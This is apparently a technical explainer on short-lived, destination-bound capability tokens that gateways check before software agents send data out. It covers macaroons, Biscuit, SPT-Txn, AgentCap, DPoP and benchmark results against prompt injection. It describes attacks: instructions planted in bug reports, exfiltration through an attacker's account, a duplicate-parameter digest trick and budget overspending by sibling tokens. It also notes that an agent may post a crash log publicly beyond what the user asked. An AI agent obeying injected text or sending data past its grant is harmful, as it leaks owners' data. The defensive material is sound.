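# Short-lived, destination-bound permissions for what software agents send out, and how they are checked at the boundary

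## The basic ideas behind outbound permissions for software agents

Outbound permissions control what a software agent may send over a network, and to whom. An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to choose which tools to call, what code to run and what requests to send. Its *egress* is the traffic that leaves the system it runs in. A system that uses outbound permissions blocks all egress by default and requires each transmission to have a permission that specifies a destination, an action and a short lifetime. A gateway outside the agent's control checks that permission before anything leaves.

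Such a permission is a kind of *capability*, the computer science term for an unforgeable permission that names both a thing and what the holder may do with it. Operating-system researchers described capabilities in the 1960s, and network researchers took up the idea in the 1980s and again in the 2000s. On a network, the sender presents the capability in a *token*, a signed data object that accompanies the request.

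### What an agent sends out

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a customer reported as case 812 in a ticket system at tickets.example. The agent calls a language model, often on another firm's servers, and each call carries source code and error messages. It also downloads packages from a public registry, pushes the finished fix to a code host, and comments on the case to tell the customer what changed. All of this is ordinary traffic, and a model may have chosen some of the bytes in any of these requests.

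After the fix, the company wants to let the agent post one comment of at most 4 KB to case 812 at tickets.example, and nothing else. An *allowlist* is a list of permitted destinations, with everything else refused. If its entries are only host names, it cannot express this rule, because an agent allowed to reach tickets.example could also post to case 813, or post to case 812 a thousand times. *Destination binding* allows finer control by limiting a token to a stated receiver, which may be a host, a path or an account at that host, so the company's token can name case 812 itself.

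### How data leaves without permission

A language model reads its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so a sentence a stranger plants in a bug report can act as a command. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, this *indirect prompt injection* is the primary threat to coding agents. The planted text can arrive in a repository, a pull request, the code's change history or a tool's response. NVIDIA's AI Red Team lists three mandatory defences: controlling egress (outbound network traffic), blocking writes outside the agent's workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files. If egress controls stop the agent from reaching arbitrary sites, an injected instruction needs another exploit to send data out.

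A developer could instead approve each request by hand, but NVIDIA warns that people who must approve requests repeatedly may stop reading them. It still recommends a fresh approval for each action that would break the isolation rules, and it rejects one-time approvals that cover later runs.

An agent can also send data to the wrong place without an attacker's involvement. If it cannot reach the ticket system, it might publish its crash log on a public site and give the customer a link, since that would also finish the task. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, point out that agents can disclose information in the wrong context, or go beyond what the user asked, even when they operate as intended. A check outside the agent does not need to establish why the agent sent a request. It would block the crash log because the log has no permission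 to go to that site.

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as evidence of who is calling. NVIDIA notes that developers' machines hold many of them, often in the folder where the agent works. A thief who copies one can use it from another machine, whose traffic doesn't pass through the company's gateway. One defence is *credential injection*, in which a *proxy* (a program that makes network requests on another program's behalf) adds the real credential to the request, so the agent never holds it.

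### Signatures, encrypted connections and names

Tokens rely on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically related keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. If the company signs a token for case 812, the agent cannot turn it into a valid token for case 813, because the gateway can detect the change without contacting the issuer.

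A signature alone does not stop someone from using a stolen token, because an exact copy is as valid as the original. With *proof of possession*, the token names a key pair and the sender must also sign with the private key, so a copied token is not enough. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a common procedure in which the verifier supplies a random string, the agent signs it, and the verifier checks the signature against the agent's public key. The proposal keeps the private key in a separate module, outside the language model's context, so that injected text cannot make the model reveal it. To stop someone from copying and resending a whole request, each request carries a *nonce*, a value that the gateway accepts only once.

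The agent connects to tickets.example over TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses. TLS encrypts the traffic and identifies the server by a certificate, in which a known issuer confirms with its signature that a public key belongs to a domain name. Because of this encryption, a gateway that only relays the connection can usually see the host's name, but not the case number or the comment. To check those, the gateway has to end the agent's encrypted connection itself, read the request, and open a second connection to the destination.

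Before software can connect to tickets.example, the Domain Name System (DNS) must translate that name into a numeric address. It does this by passing the query to servers that can answer it, and the last of these may belong to the domain's owner. The query is therefore egress too, and the name it contains can reach an outside party even if no connection follows. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated, trusted servers.

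### The confused deputy

Most programs run with authority that any code inside them can use. If the operating system lets a process connect to tickets.example, every library and script in that process can also connect, for any purpose. The same is true of coding agents on a large scale, because they run command-line tools with the user's permissions. With a capability, the program must instead select the authority for each act by presenting the capability.

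The classic argument for the difference comes from an accident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). In about 1977, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, destroyed billing records. Staff had given the compiler a licence to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

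The compiler had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, but no way to specify which authority to use for each file. Such a program is a *confused deputy*. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. Checking for the billing file's name would protect only one of many sensitive files, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people who were entitled to write there. The engineers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. At one point the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler holds another for its statistics, and it presents the matching one each time it writes. A user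 who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

An agent that reads case 812 with the company's credentials in its process is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the company's authority on instructions that may come from a stranger. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security firm Semgrep, makes the same comparison.

Access control lists and capabilities can record the same permissions, but Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, modelled both kinds of system formally and proved them fundamentally different. Subramanian and Sengupta show the overlap in a table with resources down the side and users across the top: each row is an access control list, and each column is one user's capabilities. The table records only who may do what. It doesn't record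 which permission a program is exercising at a given moment, which is where the compiler went wrong.

Even so, an agent with a token for one comment on case 812 can still fill that comment with the wrong 4 KB.

### From memory segments to packets

*Capability Based Computer Systems* (Levy, 1984) traces the concept of a capability to Dennis and Van Horn, whose *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966) dealt with computers that run many users' work at once. In their scheme, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object and states the permitted actions, which for a segment of memory are reading, writing and executing. Input and output also require a capability, so even this early design let a program send something to a device only with specific permission.

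The owner of an object can grant others access to it. A computation can also pass some of its rights to a subordinate computation, such as the right to execute a segment without the right to read it, but it cannot pass on rights it does not hold. When applied to tokens, this is called *narrowing*, or attenuation, and means deriving a new token that permits less than the original.

In a single computer, the core of the operating system can maintain these lists and prevent forgery. Two organisations' networks have no such shared core, so cryptography has to take its place. *Visa Protocols for Controlling Inter-Organizational Datagram Flow* (Estrin, Mogul and colleagues, 1988; journal version by Estrin, Mogul and Tsudik, 1989) describes how to do this for packets that cross an organisation's border. A host that wants to send applies to an access control server at each end. The source organisation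 must permit the exit and the destination organisation the entry. If both approve, the host can stamp each packet with visas, which are cryptographic marks that the border gateways verify. A gateway drops packets that lack a valid mark. The permission lasts until the visa expires or an organisation withdraws it early, which is called *revocation*.

It still makes sense for the server to make the demanding policy decision once per connection and for the gateway to verify only that the visa is valid and properly used. But the visa designers assumed that an organisation could trust certain hosts not to misuse their visas, and a company can hardly extend that trust to an agent that reads strangers' text. The designers also accepted that a malicious host might signal to the outside by sending duplicate packets.

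Network capabilities in the 2000s addressed a different problem, floods of unwanted traffic that cut a server off. The receiver grants the permission, because it is the victim of a flood. In *SIFF* (Yaar, Perrig and Song, 2004), a sender obtains a capability through a handshake, routers along the path verify it, and the receiver can end the flow by declining to renew it. *A DoS-limiting Network Architecture* (Yang, Wetherall and Anderson, 2005) points out that a sender granted a capability by mistake can then flood the receiver at any rate until it expires. In TVA, the system that paper proposes, a capability permits only N bytes within the next T seconds, for instance 100 KB in 10 seconds. Each router computes its part of the capability from the two addresses, the time and its own secret, which makes the result hard to forge and of little use to another sender. The 4 KB limit on the agent's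 comment similarly limits the damage from a permission granted by mistake.

The original Internet let any host send any amount of traffic to any destination, limited only by congestion. *Off by Default!* (Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues, 2005) proposed reversing that default, so that a router may forward a packet from host A to host B only if B has explicitly signaled to the network that it will accept traffic from A.

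Permission to send data has to come from the side that owns the data, because the receiver's consent doesn't prevent leaks. If an injected instruction directs the agent to send customer data to an attacker's server, the attacker will consent to receive it.

### The 2026 proposal for agents

Tran and colleagues want an agent to reach nothing by default and to receive a narrow, revocable set of capabilities for each task. Each capability states the allowed destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. A trusted policy authority issues the capabilities, and the agent cannot issue its own. They name SIFF, TVA and *Off by Default* as models, although in all three the receiver decides what traffic to allow. The visas, which they do not cite, are closer to this proposal because the source organisation also decided what could leave.

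Tran and colleagues argue for placing the control in the network, so they have to answer the end-to-end argument, a well-known principle of network design. It holds that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. They reply that the endpoint here is the agent, and that an agent that can be manipulated cannot reliably block its own leaks.

Their design enforces permissions with a sidecar, a program that runs beside each agent and intercepts its requests, tool calls and messages. The sidecar can allow, redact or refuse each one, or ask the user. Fixed rules handle the clear cases. They can block an unapproved destination but cannot stop an agent from sending too much to an approved one, so a second engine handles the other cases using context, such as the sensitivity of the data and the user's intent. However, some of that context comes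 from the agent, and the researchers concede that an attacker may manipulate it to obtain an approval. They present a reference design but no measurements. Earlier capabilities protected bandwidth, and the researchers leave open how fine-grained a capability should be when it protects private information.

### The path of one comment

On its way to case 812 the comment follows a single line:

agent → proxy → egress gateway → tickets.example

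The company trusts the agent with very little, since the design assumes that the agent may already be following a hidden instruction. The agent still controls the wording of the comment.

The proxy must identify the process making each request and keep secret any credential it adds. To identify the process, it can rely on *attestation*, a signed statement, rooted in hardware or the operating system, of which software is running. The operating system must make the proxy the only way out, because an agent with a second route can send data without a token. Tran and colleagues likewise conclude from Ethane, a 2007 design for centrally managed networks, that a network policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the point of enforcement.

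The *egress gateway* is the proxy at the system's edge that decides whether each request may leave. For the comment, it must confirm that the token is genuine and still valid, that the request goes to case 812, that the text is no longer than 4 KB and that no earlier comment has used up the permission. The company relies on the gateway to make these checks every time and to *fail closed*, which means refusing any request it cannot fully check. The gateway cannot correct a bad grant, though. If the policy authority signs a token for the whole ticket system, a comment on any case will pass, so the company must trust whoever writes the policy as much as it trusts the gateway.

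The receiving service, tickets.example, must still file the comment under the right case and show it only to people who may read that case. No token governs what happens there. Tran and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their architecture, which cannot monitor what an outside service does with data after it leaves the enterprise.

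## What a destination-bound token says and how it is narrowed

The company's permission for one comment on case 812 is a short list of fields with a signature over all of them. Here is the token in full, with the long key, digest and signature values shortened:

```
identifier    c812-01
issuer        policy.company.example
holder        the agent's public key, 3b..e1
audience      egress.company.example
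destination   tickets.example, port 443
account       company-support
method        POST
path          /cases/812/comments (exact match)
form          JSON with a single field, "text"
size limit    4,096 bytes
digest        SHA-256 of the body, 7c..09
use count     1
expiry        7 October 2026, 14:05:00 UTC
signature     the issuer's, over every line above, a4..5d
```

### The fields

The gateway uses the issuer's name in the token to find the public key for checking the signature. It has to look the name up in its own list of trusted issuers, because anyone can write a name into a token. The holder field identifies the key used for proof of possession.

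The audience is the party that reads the token, and the destination is the party that receives the data. In an ordinary web login they are the same service. Here the gateway reads the token and tickets.example receives the comment, so the token needs a field for each. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) also has separate fields for the relying party and the target of the action.

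The method is the action a web request performs, such as GET to fetch something, POST to submit something, or DELETE to remove something. Together, the method and the path limit the permission to one operation on one case.

A digest is a fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest for an input of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. Once a token contains the digest of the body, the size limit is redundant, because only one body will match. The token has both because the company issues it before the comment exists, when it can only limit the comment's size, and someone adds the digest after the agent has written the text. If a reviewer reads the comment before adding the digest, the agent cannot swap in another text. If the agent adds the digest without review, the digest only stops other people from using the token for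 a different comment.

The use count limits how often the permission works, and the expiry limits how long. The gateway counts uses and records any withdrawal under the identifier.

Many systems write these fields as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed object with short standard names such as "iss" for the issuer, "aud" for the audience, "exp" for the expiry and "jti" for the identifier. Designers add their own fields to describe the action.

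A token that lacks a field can permit more than its issuer intended. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a storage service that allowed only reading when it issued its tokens, so the tokens did not restrict the operation. If the service later adds a delete command, the old tokens may permit deletion. The paper suggests refusing the new operation by default, or writing the service's version into each token. An egress gateway can likewise refuse any token that lacks a method or a path.

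### Degrees of destination binding

A token can name its receiver with more or less precision, and each degree leaves something open.

| Bound to | In the example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | Every site that shares the address |
| Host name | tickets.example | Every case, operation and account there |
| Host and path | tickets.example/cases/812/comments | The account in use, and the whole body |
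| Account at the host | The same path, as company-support | Any body that the service accepts |
| Message form | The same, with one text field of at most 4 KB | The wording |

A network address is a poor way to identify a receiver, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses and a service can move to a new address while the token is still valid. A host name avoids both problems, but a token bound to a host name covers everything that host does.

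Restricting a token by path works well when the service puts the receiver in the path, as this ticket system does. A mail service may take every message at a single path, such as /send, with the recipients listed in the body. A token for that host and path would let the agent write to anyone, so the issuer has to restrict the recipient field too. A path restriction can also be too broad if the gateway treats the path as a prefix, because a token for /cases/812 then also covers /cases/8120.

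The account is easy to overlook because it often isn't in the address, and the service instead identifies it from the credential on the request. An attacker can open an account at the same permitted host, and data sent with that account's key goes to the attacker, as happened with Anthropic's Files API. To bind a token to an account, the gateway must recognise the credential or, more simply, supply it through credential injection.

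A token that restricts a message's form lets the agent write only the parts it needs to fill in. A company could go further and limit the agent to ten prepared replies, but these would rarely include the right answer for a customer with an unusual bug. More precise tokens also take more work, because someone has to know how each service structures its paths and messages, and update the rules when the service changes.

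### Narrowing with a chain of tags

Suppose a support agent may comment on any case, and it asks the coding agent to handle case 812. It should pass on a permission for that case alone. If each restriction is a yes-or-no test on a request q, a token with restrictions r₁ to rₙ permits the set

P = { q : r₁(q) and r₂(q) and … and rₙ(q) }

Adding a restriction r gives

P′ = P ∩ { q : r(q) }, so P′ ⊆ P.

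Adding a restriction to a token can shrink the set of requests it allows or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. If someone adds "at most 1 MB" to a token that already has a 4 KB limit, nothing changes, because a request must pass both tests. Expiry works the same way. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) describes a server that uses the earliest of the original expiry and any added later.

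This holds only if every addition is a restriction, so Coetzee calls a restriction language unsafe if it can express "allow X" as well as "deny unless X".

The holder must also be unable to delete a restriction. Birgisson and colleagues ensure this with HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the tag for a new message without the key, and the tag does not reveal the key. Their token, called a *macaroon*, consists of an identifier, a readable list of restrictions (called caveats), and one tag.

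The issuer keeps a root key K and computes the initial tag from the identifier:

T₀ = HMAC(K, "c812-01")

The support agent receives the identifier and T₀, which together permit comments on every case. To narrow this for the coding agent, it uses T₀ as the key and the new restriction as the message:

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "path = /cases/812/comments")

It hands over the identifier, the restriction and T₁, and keeps T₀ to itself. The coding agent then wants a small helper program to post the text, and narrows again:

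T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "body ≤ 4,096 bytes")

The helper gets the identifier, both restrictions and T₂. To remove the size limit, it would have to present T₁, but T₁ was the key used to compute T₂, and an HMAC's key cannbe recovered from its output. To change the case number to 813, it would need to compute HMAC(T₀, "path = /cases/813/comments"), and it does not have T₀ either. It can still add a restriction, because T₂ is the only key it needs to compute T₃.

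When a request arrives, the gateway uses the identifier to find K and recomputes T₀, T₁ and T₂ from the restrictions in the token. If the result matches the tag in the token, nobody has altered the restrictions. The gateway then tests the request against each restriction.

Narrowing a token limits whoever receives the narrowed version, but the party that narrowed it still has the wider one. If the coding agent reads a planted instruction after creating the helper's token, it can still use T₁ to post as much as the service will accept. A company that distrusts the agent has to narrow the token before the agent receives it.

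Macaroons also allow a restriction that someone else must confirm. Suppose the coding agent's token should work only after a review service has approved the comment:

1. Whoever adds the restriction picks a new random key R. It encrypts R twice, once together with the condition "reviewer approved" so that the review service can read it, and once under the current tag.
2. The agent sends the review service's copy to that service. If the service approves, it issues a small macaroon of its own, whose chain of tags starts from R. Birgisson and colleagues call this a discharge. It can expire within seconds.
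3. The agent ties the discharge to the main token, for instance by hashing their two tags together, and sends both. Without this step, a dishonest receiver could reuse the discharge elsewhere.
4. The gateway recomputes the tags, which lets it decrypt its own copy of R and check the discharge.

The gateway never has to contact the review service, so the company can require a human or automated review of outbound messages without building the review into the gateway.

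The weakness of macaroons is that the gateway needs the root key K to check a tag, and with K it can create any token. Birgisson and colleagues conclude that the root key cannot be widely shared, and that only the service that minted a macaroon can check it. This may be tolerable in an egress system with one gateway, since an intruder who controls the gateway can send data out without a token anyway. The risk grows when ten gateways share one key, because a break-in at one of them yields valid tokens for the other nine. Giving each gateway its own root key would contain the damage but require separate tokens for each gateway.

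Macaroons come from a paper at NDSS, an academic security conference. PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, now issues them as API tokens, and the hosting company Fly.io uses them as access tokens. Madden lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons, and says the library most people treat as the standard is quirky and not widely liked.

### Biscuit's chain of signatures

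Biscuit is a token format that still lets holders narrow a token's permissions but uses public keys instead of a shared secret. It grew out of a practical complaint at the hosting company Clever Cloud, whose *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that when a service passes along an ordinary JWT, the next service gets all the rights in it, and that macaroons fix this but need the original secret to be validated.

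A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its root private key. That block holds the basic permission and also the public half of a new, temporary key pair, and the private half travels with the token. To narrow the token, the support agent

- creates another temporary key pair,
- writes a block with the restriction and the new public key,
- signs it with the private key that came with the token, and
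- replaces that private key with the new one before passing the token on.

The gateway checks the initial block with the issuer's public key, and each later block with the public key in the block before it. The coding agent cannot remove the support agent's restriction, because continuing the chain from before that restriction would require the earlier private key, which the support agent did not pass on. Macaroons prevent removal in the same way, except that the discarded secret is a tag instead of a private key.

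A gateway needs only the root public key to verify a Biscuit token, according to the project's specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*. An intruder who copies that key can verify tokens but cannot create them, so ten gateways can share it. The token's restrictions are written in Datalog, a logic language. The gateway supplies facts about the request, such as its path and size, and the token's blocks contain checks on those facts.

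The private key inside the token only allows further narrowing. It does not identify the holder, and a thief who copies the token gets the key too. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can narrow it further. The documentation of the Haskell version on Hackage, a repository of Haskell software, calls a token open if it carries the private key and sealed if it carries a signature made with that key instead.

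Biscuit's developers first used aggregated signatures, which combine many signatures into one value, but found them complex to implement. In a proposal copied on RustRepo, they suggested the current signature chain instead, because they expected auditing every implementation to be difficult and good libraries for ordinary signatures already existed. Biscuit is now a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The project released version 6.0.0 in June 2025 and had a progress review in July 2026. It has a public specification and implementations in several languages, but no standards body has adopted it.

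Macaroons used to be much faster than public-key tokens. On a 2.33 GHz server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for a new RSA key pair. They considered this a significant overhead, since each public-key narrowing step needs a new pair. Biscuit uses Ed25519, a newer signature scheme whose keys are quick to create, and in later measurements checking a whole short chain took well under a millisecond. That delay is small for a gateway handling agents that wait seconds for a language model, so the choice between macaroons and Biscuit can depend on who should hold which key.

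### How designs for agents describe the action

Coetzee's SPT-Txn has three levels of JWT. The top level is a Compliance Attestation Token, which sets the most an actor may ever do and how many times it may delegate. Any number of Capability Tokens can follow, each a narrowed version of its parent. The bottom level is a Transaction Token for one concrete action, which should expire within seconds. In the example, the top token could permit the support agent to comment on any case, a Capability Token could give case 812 to the coding agent, and a Transaction Token would cover the one comment.

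A Transaction Token can carry an intent digest, which commits it to a tool, its parameters and a target. The issuer first writes these in a canonical form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes:

{"params":{"case":812,"text":"Fixed in 2.1"},"target":"tickets.example","tool":"post_comment"}

It then computes

digest = base64url( SHA-256( "spt-txn-intent-v1" ‖ 0x00 ‖ canonical intent ) )

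where ‖ joins strings, 0x00 is a zero byte and base64url is a way to write bytes as text. The enforcement point repeats the calculation on the actual call and refuses it if the digests differ. When an enforcement point requires intent binding, a token without the digest fails as well.

The digest check is reliable only if both sides produce the same canonical form. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to submit parameters with "case" listed twice, first as 812 and then as 813. If the issuer's software keeps the first value and the gateway's tool keeps the last, the digest matches case 812 while the comment goes to case 813. Coetzee ranks such mismatches as the most likely serious risk and requires software to reject duplicates. He also requires the issuer and verifier to share one implementation, and restricts numbers to whole numbers below 2⁵³.

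SPT-Txn's digest covers a tool call, so a gateway that receives only web requests would have to reconstruct the call before comparing it with the digest. The digest also binds the agent to what it declared, even if the declaration was bad. Coetzee acknowledges that the scheme cannot stop harm that the agent's authorisation permits, or stop an intruder who has the issuer's signing key.

The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes most Internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, its intended status is only "Experimental", and it expires on 20 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The current revision corrects two substantive errors in the previous one, which confused the top-level token with the Capability Token and attributed another specification's content to the wrong IETF document.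 Drafts like this lapse easily, and the IETF's site now lists one as expired: *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), which proposed signed policy envelopes that an egress gateway could enforce.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a preprint with working code, proposes Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, which are plain JWTs for a single tool call and Biscuit tokens for delegation. The initial block of a Biscuit token sets the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry and a maximum delegation depth. Each delegating agent then adds a signed block with narrower limits and a stated purpose. When the work is done, the last agent can append a block with the cost and a hash of the result. Because the agent reports these itself, the block shows who made the claim but not whether it is true.

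The permissions in Prakash's examples name tools, such as "search" and "browse". A browsing tool that accepts any web address can send data to any site, so a token for "browse" is not destination-bound unless the issuer adds a rule limiting the addresses. Biscuit's logic language allows such rules, but the simplest of Prakash's three policy profiles covers only tools, budget, depth and expiry.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), also a preprint, takes more of the context into account. It puts a gateway in front of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. Each token has thirteen fields, including the agent, action, resource, expiry and call budget, as well as the session, the declared purpose and a list of other permissions the agent must already hold. In the sample banking policy, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, allows one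 call and requires the agent to have permission to read the balance in the same session.

That policy names the transfer service as the resource but does not restrict the recipient. AgentCap restricts the recipient by *provenance*, the record of where a value came from. The policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction, and others as untrusted, such as the text of a retrieved document. If a recipient appears only in untrusted text, the system refuses to issue the token. In the ticket system, the check would accept case 812 because the employee named it, and reject case 813 if only a planted sentence mentioned it. This approach is useful when the company cannot know the destination in advance, but it depends on the sources being labeled correctly.

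### What a child token may inherit

Any system with delegation needs a rule for comparing a child's authority with its parent's. In AgentCap, a child token (marked with a prime) is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where a is the action, r the resource, b the call budget, e the expiry and d the number of further delegations allowed. The equal signs are stricter than they look. An agent with a token for all cases can only delegate all cases, with fewer calls or less time. If the coding agent should have case 812 and nothing else, the policy engine must issue a separate token for that case.

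SPT-Txn allows more kinds of narrowing. Numbers are upper limits that a child token can lower, lists can be cut to a subset, and text values must stay the same. A parent token that lists cases 811, 812 and 813 can therefore have a child that lists only 812. Each token also contains a hash of its parent, which stops someone from attaching a valid child to a parent that never authorised it.

Subramanian and Sengupta, whose proposal ties tokens to an agent's identity, note in a footnote that whether a child grant is narrower than its parent depends on the domain. A program can compare 1,500 with 5,000, but it needs information about the ticket system to determine whether "comments on open cases" is narrower than "comments on cases from this month". With macaroons, the gateway skips this comparison and tests the request against every restriction in the chain. SPT-Txn does the same when it evaluates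 a request. If the parent has a 4 KB size limit and the child doesn't specify a size, the parent's limit still applies. A gateway that read only the child would apply no size limit.

### Measured cost and resistance to attack

Prakash measured tokens on one laptop. The single-call form takes 356 bytes, and verification took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. The chained form grows with every delegation:

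| Delegations | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Verification, Python | Verification, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Creating, delegating and checking tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds in ten runs where one agent delegated to another, both using a real language model. These tests did not include traffic between data centres or sustained load, but the share of time was so small that the cryptography is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

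Prakash also made 600 attempts to misuse tokens, 100 for each of six kinds of attack, and the system rejected all of them. Plain JWTs stopped four kinds, including altered and expired tokens. They did not stop delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a stated purpose, because plain JWTs have no rules against either. The result is good evidence that the code follows its specification, but weaker evidence that it would stop other kinds of attack.

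Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which tools return text with hidden commands. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of cases in which the agent still completed the user's task.

| Model and benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
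|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to produce a misleading reply, which no check on tool calls can catch. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy did not protect or a data source that nobody had labelled, and a careful attacker would look for such gaps. The researchers wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own tool and task descriptions and froze them before the tests. This kept them from adjusting the policies to fit the results, but it assumes more knowledge of the tasks than most companies have. They ran each condition once, so small differences in the table may be chance.

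The tests also give some idea of how narrow a permission should be. In a separate scenario, a baseline that limited only lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through, including malicious ones, before the budget ran out. Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, in which the model itself writes a policy for each task. Progent's policies were often too narrow. They listed only the argument values that the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls, and Progent completed 59.64% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

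### Two children and one budget

Suppose the support agent has a token for ten comments on case 812 and delegates to two helpers. AgentCap's rule requires that a delegated budget not exceed the original (b′ ≤ b), so each helper may receive a valid token for ten comments. Together the two tokens allow twenty comments, and the support agent could post ten more itself.

Further delegation multiplies the total. If every agent passes its full budget b to k children, down to a depth of d, the tokens add up to

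b × (1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ)

With ten comments per agent, two children each and a depth of three, 15 agents can make 10 × 15 = 150 comments. The depth limit caps the length of each chain, but not the number of children per agent.

The gateway cannot find the problem by checking signatures, because every step satisfies the rule on its own. It follows one chain from the helper's token up to the original, and the other helper's token is not in that chain.

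Whether the helpers can spend the budget twice depends on how the gateway counts spending. AgentCap's gateway checks the remaining budget before each call, but Suresh and Gao's rule does not limit the sum across siblings. If the gateway keeps a separate count for each token, each helper gets its own ten. In their delegation tests, all nine attempts to enlarge authority or reuse it in an unrelated session were rejected, but those faults are different from overspending across siblings. Prakash states explicitly that a token's budget is a ceiling for that token, that the verifier does not add up spending, and that the software running the agents has to enforce the total.

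The same question arises with money. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a travel agent with a budget of USD 5,000 gives a flight-booking agent USD 1,500. If the only check is that each grant is smaller than the budget it comes from, the travel agent could also give the hotel agent USD 4,500. Together, the two grants would exceed the user's limit by USD 1,000.

One fix is to make the parent divide its budget so that the children's shares total at most b. But the parent may be the agent that has read a hidden instruction, and if it can create child tokens on its own, nobody sees all of them. To enforce the limit, the issuer would have to create or register every child token, which loses the main convenience of holder-side narrowing.

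The other fix is for the gateway to count each comment against every token in the chain. Each comment reduces both the helper's budget and the support agent's, and the gateway refuses a request if either has run out. If one helper posts six comments and the other posts four, the support agent's budget is at zero. The second helper still has six comments left on its own token, but the gateway refuses its next one.

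The gateway must check and reduce the count in a single step, or two requests that arrive together could both use the last unit. If there are several gateways, they need either a shared counter or a fixed share of the budget each. A gateway can verify a signature without contacting anyone, but the signature doesn't show what other gateways have already let through.

Macaroons make the shared count easy, because every token derived from the same original keeps that original's identifier. A separate limit for each helper takes more work and needs its own label among the restrictions. For the single comment on case 812, the gateway can count uses of c812-01. Whichever helper posts first uses up the permission, and the gateway refuses the other.

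## Binding a token to a key held in hardware

Without its holder field, the token for case 812 would be a *bearer token*, which works for whoever presents it. Copies can leak through logs, crash reports or a program's memory. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues list Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, among the unforeseen ways tokens have leaked.

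A stolen egress token is of little use to a thief elsewhere on the internet if the company's gateway accepts connections only from inside. But if another agent behind the same gateway has read a planted instruction and finds the token in a shared log, it can use the token to post to case 812 before the rightful agent does.

### Signing each request

DPoP (RFC 9449) is an IETF standard for OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens. It ties a token to a key pair and requires a new signature for every request. Applied to the comment, it works like this:

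1. The agent's side creates a key pair. When it asks the issuer for a token, it sends the public key in a short statement signed with the private key.
2. The issuer checks the signature and writes a SHA-256 hash of the public key into the token.
3. For each request, the agent's side creates a *proof*, a small signed object with the public key, the method, the address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token.
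4. The gateway checks the proof's signature with the public key inside the proof. It then hashes that key and compares the result with the hash in the token.
5. The gateway compares the method, address, time and token hash in the proof with the request it has received.

Anyone can create a key pair and sign a proof with it, so the check must also compare the signing key with the one bound to the token. The token hash stops someone from reusing a proof with a different token. Without the hash, if the agent had one token to comment as company-support and another to comment as company-security, a proof captured for the first would also work with the second.

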